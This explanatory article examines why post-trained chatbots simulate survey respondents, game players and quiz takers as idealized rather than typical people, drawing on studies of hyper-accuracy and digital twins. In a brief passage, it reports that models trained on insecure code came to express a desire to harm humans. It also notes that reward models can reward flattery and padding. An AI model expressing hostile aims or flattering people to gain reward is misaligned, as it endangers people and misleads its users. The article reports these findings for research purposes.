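# Tuned chatbots answering as idealized rather than typical humans

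## What post-training does to a model's answers

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out as such models, and their developers then train them further to make them useful and safe to talk to. Social scientists have begun to use the finished chatbots as stand-ins for human participants, giving them survey questions or economic games and treating their replies as a guide to what people would do.

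Chatbots often give answers that are too good to be typical of people. In several experiments they have answered more accurately than most people, chosen more consistently or given away more money, even when told to imitate an ordinary person. One explanation is that people who rate answers during post-training reward the ones they approve of, which differ from what people actually do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, relate this to an old distinction in the social sciences between *normative* theories of how people should act and *descriptive* accounts of how they do act. Post-training may turn a fairly good descriptive model of people into a normative one.

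### From next-word prediction to chatbot

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may add a second quiz question, a list of four options, or a forum reply that confidently gives the wrong answer, Sydney. These are all plausible continuations because people write all of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to keep many characters in mind. To continue a forum thread well, the model must simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and mistakes.

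*Post-training* is the name for everything that comes after next-word prediction, and it usually has three stages.

The imitation stage, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to produce responses like the good ones it is shown for sample requests. After this stage, the model answers a request instead of continuing its text. The sample responses are their writers' best work, so they rarely contain common mistakes such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

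In the preference stage, people compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Flattery and padding can also earn a high score, a known weakness that *What Broke & Why* attributes to using a model as the judge.

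Reasoning training replaces the judge with a program that checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Models that learn this way to work through a problem step by step before answering are *reasoning models*, and those without this training are *conversational models*. A *tuned model*, which many papers call an "aligned" model, is any model that has been through post-training.

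Developers have a definite character in mind during post-training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current statement of aims for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to help people "in the way that a good person would" and acknowledge that its behavior may fall short. Anthropic also uses the document directly in training, by having Claude consult it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses.

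Presumably few of those conversations are economic games or psychology experiments, but Marks and colleagues suggest how training on everyday requests could still change what a model does in a laboratory task. On their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. In their best-known example, models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests went on to express a desire to harm humans, although nothing in the training examples mentioned harm. Generosity could plausibly spread in the same way, from polite conversation to a game about money. The three researchers are unsure how complete their account is, but it does explain why a model might share generously without anyone having trained it to share.

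### Choosing, role-playing and predicting

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say in the decision. A researcher can present this game to a tuned model in three ways, and studies often mix them.

The researcher can ask the model how much it would give, ask it to answer as a person the researcher describes (a *persona prompt*), or ask it what people who play this game will do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) write the persona prompt as a short interview in which the participant states their age, nationality, education and other details.

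Suppose the model answers "$5", half the money, every time. If it was asked for its own choice, this is not a mistake, because it wasn't asked to be typical. Nor is it a mistake if the model was answering as one described person, since some people do give half. But if it answers as a thousand different people and they all give half, the results are unrealistic, because real people's answers would vary. As a prediction of what players give, "$5" is wrong if most give less.

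Someone who would give away half of a sum of money may expect strangers to keep nearly all of it. So a finding that tuned models are generous when they choose for themselves doesn't show whether they expect others to be generous. Shapira and colleagues use game theory to stress the difference between playing a game and predicting how others will play it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. They point out that a model that always played its equilibrium strategy would predict real people badly, because people depart from equilibrium in systematic ways.

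The tasks also call for different measurements. To learn what a model chooses, researchers usually run it many times and count the replies. To learn what it predicts, they can ask for a forecast in words or, without having it write a reply, read the probabilities it assigns to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. Either way, they get an *answer distribution*, the share of answers for each option. Human answers vary mostly because people differ from one another, whereas repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. A model can therefore match the average human answer without matching how widely human answers vary.

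### Three ideals that can conflict

"Idealized" is a loose word, and a tuned model could drift toward at least three different ideals.

An idealized answer can be one of three things. It can be the correct answer, which exists for questions like the capital of Australia, arithmetic and logic puzzles. It can be the answer of the payoff-maximizing agent in economics textbooks, who takes whatever earns the most under the rules. Or it can be the answer of a kind and fair person, who shares, cooperates and gives no offense.

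Different parts of post-training plausibly favor different ideals. Shapira and colleagues describe preference training as selecting for answers that raters find cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, which suggests that it favors the ideal of a kind person. A program that checks mathematics rewards only correctness. Reasoning training may also favor the ideal of a payoff-maximizing agent, since payoffs can be calculated, but this is a guess that only experiments can settle.

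Different ideals can call for different answers. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $10 with another, a payoff-maximizing player keeps all $10, a fair player gives away $5, and there is no correct answer. In another game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The textbook solution is zero, but if the guesses average 30, a player who says zero loses to one who says 20. When a friend asks for an opinion on a bad poem, the correct answer differs from the kind one.

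With three ideals to choose from, almost any gap between a model and people can look like a drift toward one of them. A model that gives more than people do can be called kind, and one that gives less can be called rational. The claim that post-training makes models normative is therefore testable only if researchers specify in advance which ideal a given kind of training should favor in a given task. They also need to compare the chatbot with its base model, which might already give the same good answers. Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues have both made such comparisons.

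### How a reward shifts the shares

Preference training has an exact description, at least in idealized form. The developers want answers with a high reward. They also want the model to stay near its starting point, because a model that chases one reward too hard gets worse at other things. So the training maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: take the logarithm of (new probability ÷ base probability) for each answer, and average it over the answers that the new model gives. The best possible solution is

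new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) contains a full proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

The proof relies on the fact that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That holds only if reward − β × log(new ÷ base) is the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted" version of the starting model. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

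As an invented example, suppose that a base model playing the dictator game with $10 keeps everything in 40% of runs, gives away $2 in 30% and splits evenly in 30%. Raters like fairness, so the three answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the original shares by these gives 0.40, 0.82 and 2.22, which sum to 3.43. Dividing by that sum gives new shares of about 12%, 24% and 65%.

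| | Keep all | Give $2 | Split evenly | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 30% | $2.10 |
| Reward tilt, β = 10 | 36% | 30% | 33% | $2.27 |
| Reward tilt, β = 1 | 12% | 24% | 65% | $3.70 |
| Reward tilt, β = 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 86% | $4.54 |
| Base shares squared and rescaled | 47% | 26% | 26% | $1.85 |

A large penalty for departing from the original model (β = 10) leaves the model almost unchanged. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares every multiplier, and the selfish answer, which had been the most common, nearly disappears.

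With β = 1, always splitting evenly would earn the full reward of 2, but the distance would be log(1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.20, for a net score of 0.80. The untouched base model scores higher, with an average reward of 0.90 and no penalty. The tilted shares score about 1.23, the highest possible, which is why the model doesn't split evenly every time. Without the penalty, always splitting evenly would score highest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the maximization of average reward itself, which the penalty only resists.

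Real training departs from the formula in several ways. The formula's "base model" is a reference model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identifies as the model from the previous training stage. That model has often already been trained by imitation, so the 40% of selfish answers might have shrunk before any reward was applied. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same mathematics covers rewards from human preference and rewards from a checking program, but the algorithms in use only approximate it. Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents also have no penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models up to K3 among them, and reports that in one of his own recipes a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so his team set β to zero. The formula is therefore best used to understand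 the direction in which a reward shifts a model's answers, since it cannot give the size of the shift in any actual chatbot.

### Narrowing and moving

The last row of the table shows a different operation, squaring the base shares and rescaling them. The squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which rescale to about 47%, 26% and 26%. The selfish answer is still the most common, and its share has grown. Using the tenth power instead of the square would raise its share to about 90%. As the power increases further, the model gets closer to always giving the base model's most common answer.

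This is called *sharpening*, and it narrows a distribution without moving it. It uses no judgment about which answer is better. The reward formula produces sharpening when the reward for an answer is just the logarithm of its base probability, a "self-reward" that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies. This reward is higher for answers the base model was already more likely to give, and with β = 1 it squares the shares exactly.

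Both operations make a model more predictable, and a researcher who measures only the variety of its answers could not tell them apart, but they have very different consequences for simulating people. Narrowing can be reversed in a case like this one, because taking the square roots of the squared shares and rescaling them gives 40%, 30% and 30% again. (For one-word answers, raising a chatbot's "temperature" setting to 2 has this effect.) Doing the same to the tilted shares at β = 1 gives about 21%, 30% and 49%. The answers are more varied, but the even split is still the most common, and a researcher could not tell from these shares that the base model's most common answer was to keep the money.

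Researchers who study reasoning disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's distribution, concentrating probability on lines of reasoning the base model already favored, or changes it in other ways. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* cites recent analyses in which the gains look like sharpening. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measures sharpening by finding the single exponent that best turns a model's probabilities before reinforcement learning into its probabilities afterward, and treats the remaining difference as change that sharpening cannot explain. The best-fitting exponent tended to rise during training, though it varied a good deal between samples. By contrast, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained three small models on mathematics problems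 and compared training toward sharper versions of themselves with training on a task reward. Sharpening brought limited gains, while the task reward could bring large and stable ones.

Mathematics problems are a poor way to tell whether post-training has moved a model toward an ideal or only made it repeat its most common answer. A capable model's most common answer to these problems is often the right one, so both changes often produce the same result. Telling them apart requires tasks where most people do one thing and endorse another, such as the dictator game with the invented numbers.

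## Simulated quiz takers who know the exact answers

People often get general-knowledge questions wrong, and in many different ways, so a quiz is a simple check on whether a model can imitate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had OpenAI's models answer a quiz as 1,500 different people. With the newer models, most of these simulated people gave the exact melting point of aluminum. The researchers called this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*, in which simulated people give correct answers where real people make varied errors. They posted a first version in August 2022 and later added newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

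### The Turing Experiment

Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for one person in conversation. A machine can do well by imitating someone unusual, and one early program had some success as a 13-year-old troublemaker. Aher and colleagues instead wanted to know which human behaviors a model can reproduce across a whole group. In their *Turing Experiment*, a model simulates every participant in a study, and researchers compare the results with those from real participants.

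The procedure takes in participants' details, such as their names, and the conditions of the study, and produces a written record of each simulated session. It should be "zero-shot", meaning that neither the prompt nor the model's training data includes results from that study, because otherwise the model could just repeat them. The researchers admit this is hard to guarantee for models that other people trained on enormous collections of text.

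In the quiz prompt, someone asks Ms. Huang a question. She cannot look anything up and has been told to make her best guess if she is unsure. The question is followed by a line for her answer, which stops at an open bracket, and the model fills in the number. The prompt is an unfinished document about Ms. Huang, not an instruction to be her, so it works for both base and tuned models.

The researchers created names by taking 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data and combining each surname with Mr., Ms. and Mx. The prompt contains nothing else about the participant, not even an age. While working on the wording, they checked only whether the models replied with whole numbers, not how accurate the numbers were. This kept them from choosing, even by accident, the wording that gave the most interesting result.

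### How real crowds answer

The quiz was an attempt to reproduce the *wisdom-of-crowds effect*, in which the middle or average of many guesses is closer to the truth than most individual guesses. In a famous example from 1907, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median, or middle guess, was only 9 pounds off, an error of less than 1%. The individual guesses were much more scattered, with an *interquartile range* (the width of the middle half of the guesses) of 74 pounds. The effect occurs because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel out.

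Five of the ten questions, and the human answers to them, come from *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013). The researchers asked 52 people 32 general-knowledge questions. The guesses typically had a long tail of very high numbers, which can badly distort an average but hardly affects a median. People's confidence had almost no correlation with their error, although those who chose the highest of six confidence levels gave a good answer about 80% of the time.

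A crowd's median guess is reliable only if its members make different errors. The median guess for the number of bones in an adult was 190, fairly close to the true 206. For the length of a year on Mars, the median was 365 Earth days, but the correct answer is 687. Many people presumably gave the length of a year on Earth, and collecting more guesses of that kind doesn't make the median more accurate. A faithful simulation would have to reproduce both the scattered errors and the shared ones.

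Aher and colleagues wrote the other five questions in case the models had seen the 2013 study during training. These cover topics such as the speed of light and the number of keys on a piano and have no human answers for comparison.

### The results

The original GPT-3, called davinci, is a base model. The text-davinci models, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are tuned. The table gives the median answer to six of the ten questions, with the interquartile range in parentheses.

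| Question | Truth | People | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of aluminum (°C) | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 38 (4) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
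| Year on Mars (Earth days) | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 365 (254) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air (m/s) | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (2) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |
| Chromosomes in a dog | 78 | no data | 16 (38) | 54 (24) | 38 (0) | 78 (0) | 78 (0) |

A range of zero means that at least half of the simulated people gave the same number. With text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, this happened on all ten questions, and the number was always correct. Most of their simulated people gave the speed of light to the last digit, 299,792,458 meters per second. Such a crowd shows no wisdom-of-crowds effect because its members make hardly any errors that could cancel out.

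GPT-4 rounded two of its answers, giving 340 for the speed of sound and 300,000,000 for the speed of light. People round too, but almost all of GPT-4's simulated people gave the same rounded figure for the speed of light, so their answers were no more varied than those of ChatGPT's simulated people.

The problem also appeared outside the quiz. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a short story about Alice, a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon, that included her estimates of the distance and travel time. In the story, Alice has overheard her father say that the moon is about 238,900 miles away, and she knows that the family car goes 60 miles per hour. Using her fingers and toes, she works out that the drive would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. Both figures are correct to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 added childlike details to the story but still gave Alice its own arithmetic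 ability. The researchers worry that a science tutor built on such a model might assume that every student already knows the melting point of aluminum.

### Three experiments with more human results

The researchers also simulated three classic experiments, and in these text-davinci-002 behaved much more like people.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept even $1, but real people often turn down unfair offers. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of names and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "accept" and "reject". With text-davinci-002, simulated people almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which closely matches human studies. The less capable models hardly responded to the size of the offer. With text-davinci-001, about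 60% of simulated people accepted $0.

The names also affected the results, perhaps too much. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from women 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from men only 20% of the time. Some human studies find sex differences in this game, but not consistently.

*Garden-path sentences* are grammatical sentences that mislead the reader partway through, such as "As Henry whittled the stick that was long and bumpy broke in half." A comma after "whittled" removes the difficulty. People simulated with text-davinci-002 were more likely to call such a sentence ungrammatical when the comma was missing. This was true for all 24 sentences from an earlier human study, and overall for 24 new sentences that the researchers wrote.

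The last of the three was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks are fake and the victim is an actor. At 300 volts, the 20th of 30 levels, the victim pounds on the wall and stops answering. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation. That difference could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Of the 25 simulated people who stopped early, 23 stopped after the 300-volt level, where many of Milgram's participants also stopped. Because the model's training data surely included descriptions of Milgram's study, the researchers also invented a scenario in which the participant wakes a sleepy driver by submerging her in water. Again, 75 of 100 simulated people obeyed to the end.

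text-davinci-002 didn't drift toward either the payoff-maximizing ideal, which would accept $1, or the kind one, which would refuse to shock anybody. Yet on six of the ten quiz questions, the same model already gave the exact answer with a range of zero, possibly because the quiz asks for facts that a model can memorize, while no memorized fact settles whether Ms. Huang accepts $2. Garden-path sentences do have a correct answer, since all of them are grammatical, but text-davinci-002 may have been bad at parsing them itself, which would explain why its simulated people made human errors.

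The researchers ran these three experiments before text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and they didn't run them on davinci. So the results can't show whether post-training made the simulations better or worse, or whether the later models' simulated subjects would still have obeyed Milgram's experimenter.

### Did tuning cause the distortion?

Aher and colleagues suspected that it did, because OpenAI trained its newer models to be more truthful. To check, they lined up four models that they presumed had gone through increasing amounts of tuning. The number of questions with an exactly correct median and a range of zero rises steadily:

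- davinci: 0 of 10
- text-davinci-001: 4 of 10
- text-davinci-002: 6 of 10
- text-davinci-003: 10 of 10

This fits the hypothesis, but the four models differ in more than their tuning. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belong to the GPT-3.5 series, which started from newer base models than davinci, and OpenAI never released the full details of the four models' training. If the newer base models had learned more facts, they might have given more accurate answers even without tuning.

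According to OpenAI's public index of its models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained to imitate answers that people wrote and model answers that raters gave top marks. Only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning with a reward model. If this is right, reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the distortion, because text-davinci-001 already gave 660 for aluminum with a range of zero. Reinforcement learning may still have made the distortion more complete. For example, text-davinci-002's answers to the Mars question were scattered around 366, while text-davinci-003's were all 687.

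Some of the tuned models' answers were uniform but wrong. Asked for 100 °C in Fahrenheit, text-davinci-001 answered 38, with a range of only 4, which is about what 100 °F is in Celsius. Text-davinci-002 gave dogs 38 chromosomes, the correct number for a cat, with a range of zero. A much smaller tuned model, text-curie-001, had a median of 6 for the number of human bones, with a range of 1. So hyper-accuracy may have arisen because tuning made the answers more uniform and the larger models had memorized enough for the uniform answer to be correct. If 660 was already davinci's most common answer for aluminum, narrowing alone could have produced the later result. The published medians and ranges don't settle this, because they don't include the most common answer.

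It's also unclear whether davinci simulated people well. Its answers varied a lot, but so would the answers of a program that typed random numbers. Of the five questions with human data, its range was wider than the human range on three and narrower on two. Its median for the Fahrenheit question was 100, which repeats the number in the question, whereas the human median was 200. On the Mars question, the tuned model text-davinci-002 matched people best. Its median was 366 and its range 322, compared with 365 and 376 for people and 327 and 658 for davinci. At least on this question, some tuning went along with a more human mistake, though the next model no longer made it.

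### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are now obsolete. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ten questions on models from 2025 or 2026, or on the base and tuned versions of the same model, but several newer studies test parts of the explanation.

The distortion still appears in *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a study that aimed to simulate readers of science news. The study compared a language model with 30 undergraduates on questions about recent research. The students got 35.2% right, while the model got 91.6% right when it answered directly and 90.2% when it answered as various described readers. The model also never chose "I do not know". Fuller descriptions may not solve this kind of problem, since *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that detailed self-reports reduced several other distortions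 but not excessive rationality.

Telling a model what a person doesn't know works better, though not perfectly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 to answer as people who had never heard of a particular product or organization. The researchers asked two of the models 96 questions each about whether the person knew the item, and neither ever answered yes. But on a seven-point scale, the simulated people rated obscure but well-regarded items about 0.3 points higher than invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk against the fictitious "Psyllyer humb". They rated household chemicals with documented hazards about 0.6 points lower than the invented equivalents. These effects are small, and without human ratings it's hard to know how much the sound of the names contributed. Still, they suggest that the models'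 own knowledge affects a simulated person's opinions even when that person correctly denies having it.

Hyper-accuracy disappears when there is no fact to memorize, as expected if it depends on memorized facts. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked people and ten tuned models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup. The models were often further off than people, and some of their guesses were absurd. For one version of Llama 2, the average of 30 guesses missed by more than 4,000 times the true value, while the median missed by about 50%. For people, the average missed by 91% and the median by 57%. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, found that combining repeated estimates also reduced errors for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions chosen so that the models couldn't simply recall the answer.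 Tuned models can therefore produce varied guesses and a wisdom-of-crowds effect, but the models didn't play particular people in either study.

Comparing base models with their tuned versions gives better evidence about what tuning does. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number within a given range, a request with no correct answer, and calculated each model's exact probability of giving each number. In all 15 pairs, the tuned version was further from an even spread than its base model. In an extreme case, a small Gemma model choosing between 1 and 30 went from a nearly even spread to giving 17 practically every time. The tuned versions had different favorites, particularly for the larger ranges, so tuning was not moving them all toward some number that people approve of. This supports the idea that part of the hyper-accuracy distortion is a general narrowing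 of answers, which happens whether or not a question has a correct answer.

Narrowing a model's range of answers should do little harm when people mostly agree, and more when they don't. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring how well models predicted the share of people who chose each option in 20 collections of human answers, most of them about attitudes and choices. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that gives every option an equal share scores about 0. Across 13 matched pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The advantage shrank as people's answers became more varied, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but had the tuned models write out percentages.

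Having models write out percentages may be part of the remedy for hyper-accuracy. One of the 20 collections consists of factual questions from wisdom-of-crowds research. On these, the five best systems, all tuned, scored between 51 and 57, which is roughly halfway from an even split to the real human answers, errors included. Soós and colleagues found something similar with their simulated readers. When the model stated a probability for every option, including "I do not know", and a program then drew one answer at random, the share of correct answers came close to that of the students. A tuned model that can't convincingly play someone who doesn't know the answer may still estimate fairly well how many people would get the question wrong.

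## Simulated students and digital twins

The quiz prompts gave the models only a title and a surname, and nothing about "Ms. Huang" suggested that she wouldn't know the melting point of aluminum. Researchers have since given models much more detail, from hundreds of a real person's survey answers to a list of the skills a student lacks. The survey answers did little to make the models reproduce people's mistakes, but the lists of missing skills helped more.

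### Twins built from 500 answers

A *digital twin* is a chatbot that is given one real person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person. Startups already sell such simulated respondents. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, recording their outcomes and basic performance measures in advance.

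The participants came from a panel of about 2,000 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The questions covered personality and economic preferences and included cognitive tests and classic experiments on bias, so each twin's prompt contained mistakes its human had made. In the main runs, GPT-4.1 received a person's whole record and an instruction to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". It then answered the same new questions as the person.

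Peng and colleagues used two main measures. *Accuracy* is the average gap between a person's answers and their twin's, divided by the width of the scale and subtracted from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1, the width is 6, and the accuracy is about 0.83. *Correlation* measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who give higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

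| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so a score of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information, and its advantage over 14 demographic facts could easily be due to chance.

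The correlation rose more, and the researchers use an example to show how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full records might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still off by one point, but the twins are now in the right order.

The twins' answers were also less varied than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same chatbot gave without personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it was simulating (0.252).

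A weak correlation doesn't by itself show that the twins were idealized. The direction of their errors is better evidence of that than the size. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records, together with up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Evidently, knowing five hundred of a person's answers is only of limited help in predicting the next one, whatever the method. The researchers tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero had the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232.

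### Knowledge and consistent choice

Peng and colleagues describe one group of errors as *hyper-rationality*, in which the twins knew more than people and more often chose what a textbook would recommend. In one study, 400 people each saw six fees, such as a hotel's "resort fee" or a landlord's "valet trash fee", and tried to pick the correct definition of each from four options. People got 51.75% right, while their twins got 99.88% right, making three mistakes in 2,400 answers.

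The same people and twins also rated the fairness of the fees from 1 to 7. The averages were almost identical, 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, but the twins' ratings had half the standard deviation. As in the quiz experiments, the model did much worse at imitating people when the correct answer was available to it.

Twins also showed more knowledge of how recommendation algorithms work, and they were more likely to report considering future recommendations when choosing what to watch or read. Another study used a new questionnaire on "quantitative intuition", or how people combine analysis with intuition. On two questions about behavior, twins picked the recommended answer much more often than people did. The researchers developed the questionnaire alongside the study, so it couldn't have been in the model's training data.

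Consumer researchers use two well-known effects to test whether people choose consistently. Suppose a shopper is deciding between a cheap printer and a better, more expensive one. In the *attraction effect*, the store adds a third printer that costs as much as the second but is slightly worse. Hardly anyone buys the third printer, but more people choose the second. In the *compromise effect*, the third printer is better and more expensive than both, so the second becomes the middle option and more people choose it. A perfectly consistent shopper's preference between the first two printers wouldn't depend on the third.

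Peng and colleagues tested the attraction and compromise effects on 501 people and their digital twins, using printers, televisions and phone plans invented for the study. People showed the attraction effect, but their twins didn't. The paper's main text says the twins also failed to show the compromise effect, but according to its appendix, people didn't show it either, apart from those who took longer to decide. The two groups therefore differ only on the attraction effect, and even this difference may not mean that the twins were more rational. Overall, twins were much more likely than people to choose the option the decoy was meant to promote, so the decoy had less room to make that option more popular.

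### Memorized experiments

A *default effect* occurs when people keep the option that applies if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues tested it on 600 people with two scenarios. One repeated the wording of a famous organ-donation experiment from Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). The other asked people to choose an electricity supplier and adapted an earlier study of green energy, with new company names.

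People were more likely to choose green energy when it was the default, but the default made no clear difference to whether they became organ donors. Twins showed the opposite pattern, with no clear effect for green energy and a strong one for organ donation. When donation was the default, 88% of twins remained donors, compared with 61% of people.

GPT-4.1's training data probably included articles and textbooks describing the organ-donation experiment and its result, which a model can reproduce from memory. The twins matched the published result but not the people they were supposed to imitate. If the researchers had used only this scenario and compared the twins only with the published result, they would have concluded that the twins shared a human bias. Aher and colleagues added an invented scenario to their Milgram simulation to guard against this kind of recall.

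Memorization can therefore make a model look less human, when it gives a memorized fact that most people don't know, or more human, when it reproduces a famous bias that it may not show in less familiar situations. New test materials reduce the problem but may not remove it, because a model can still recognize the type of experiment.

A study of fake news illustrates this difficulty. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy made them more discerning about which news they shared. When Peng and colleagues repeated the procedure with entertaining headlines, people's discernment didn't reliably improve, but their digital twins' did, as the earlier research would predict. The researchers describe the twins as "idealized rational agents" who care only about sharing accurate information. But a model that had learned the earlier finding would do the same, so this study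 can't show whether the twins were giving idealized answers or repeating that finding.

Twins also responded more strongly than people to emotional prompts. Some participants wrote about a time they felt grateful, while others described their morning routine. On a seven-point scale, the people who wrote about gratitude rated their gratitude at 6.00 on average, compared with 5.19 for the others. The twins' averages were 5.67 and 4.34, a difference of 1.33 points rather than 0.81. It is more plausible that the model gave the response the exercise is designed to produce than that it simulated an especially rational person, who would hardly be easier to sway in this way.

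### A kinder view of other people

Some of the twins' errors moved their answers closer to those of an ideally kind and fair person. In a study of 1,163 people and their twins, the twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted. On the trust question, the gap between the two averages was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of people's answers. The twins were also more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone.

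Twins were also more forgiving in another study, in which people and twins rated fictional political donors. People preferred someone who gave to their own party over someone who gave to no party, while twins had the opposite preference. Twins also gave higher ratings to donors who supported both parties to find common ground, whereas people rated these donors about the same as non-donors.

Other errors don't fit an ideal of kindness. Twins were more likely than real people to agree that "people should take care of themselves". Nearly all of them also reported that their fathers' education ended with finishing high school, although the real fathers' education varied widely. That answer is no more admirable than the real ones, so this error looks more like a stereotype or a general narrowing of answers than a move toward what people endorse.

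Peng and colleagues couldn't determine where these biases came from. They suggest the biases may come from the training text, learning from human feedback or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their "base LLM" is a tuned chatbot given no personal information, not a true base model, so their study can show that tuned models distort people's answers, but not that tuning causes the distortion.

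The researchers also built twins from Centaur, a Llama model that another team had trained further to predict human behavior. These twins did worse than those built from GPT-4.1. More training on human behavior may not solve the problem, then, but the researchers note that the underlying Llama model or the format of their questions could also explain the result.

### Why test designers need wrong answers

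Makers of educational tests have a practical use for simulated students who make mistakes. They normally try out a new exam question on a large sample of students before using it, to find out how difficult it is. This is expensive, particularly for online courses and adaptive tests that constantly need new questions. Simulated students would be much cheaper, but their answers tend to be too accurate and too similar, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*.

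The standard way to estimate difficulty places students and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

exp(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance falls to about 27% if the question is one unit harder and rises to about 73% if it is one unit easier. A test designer can estimate the difficulty of each question from many students' answers.

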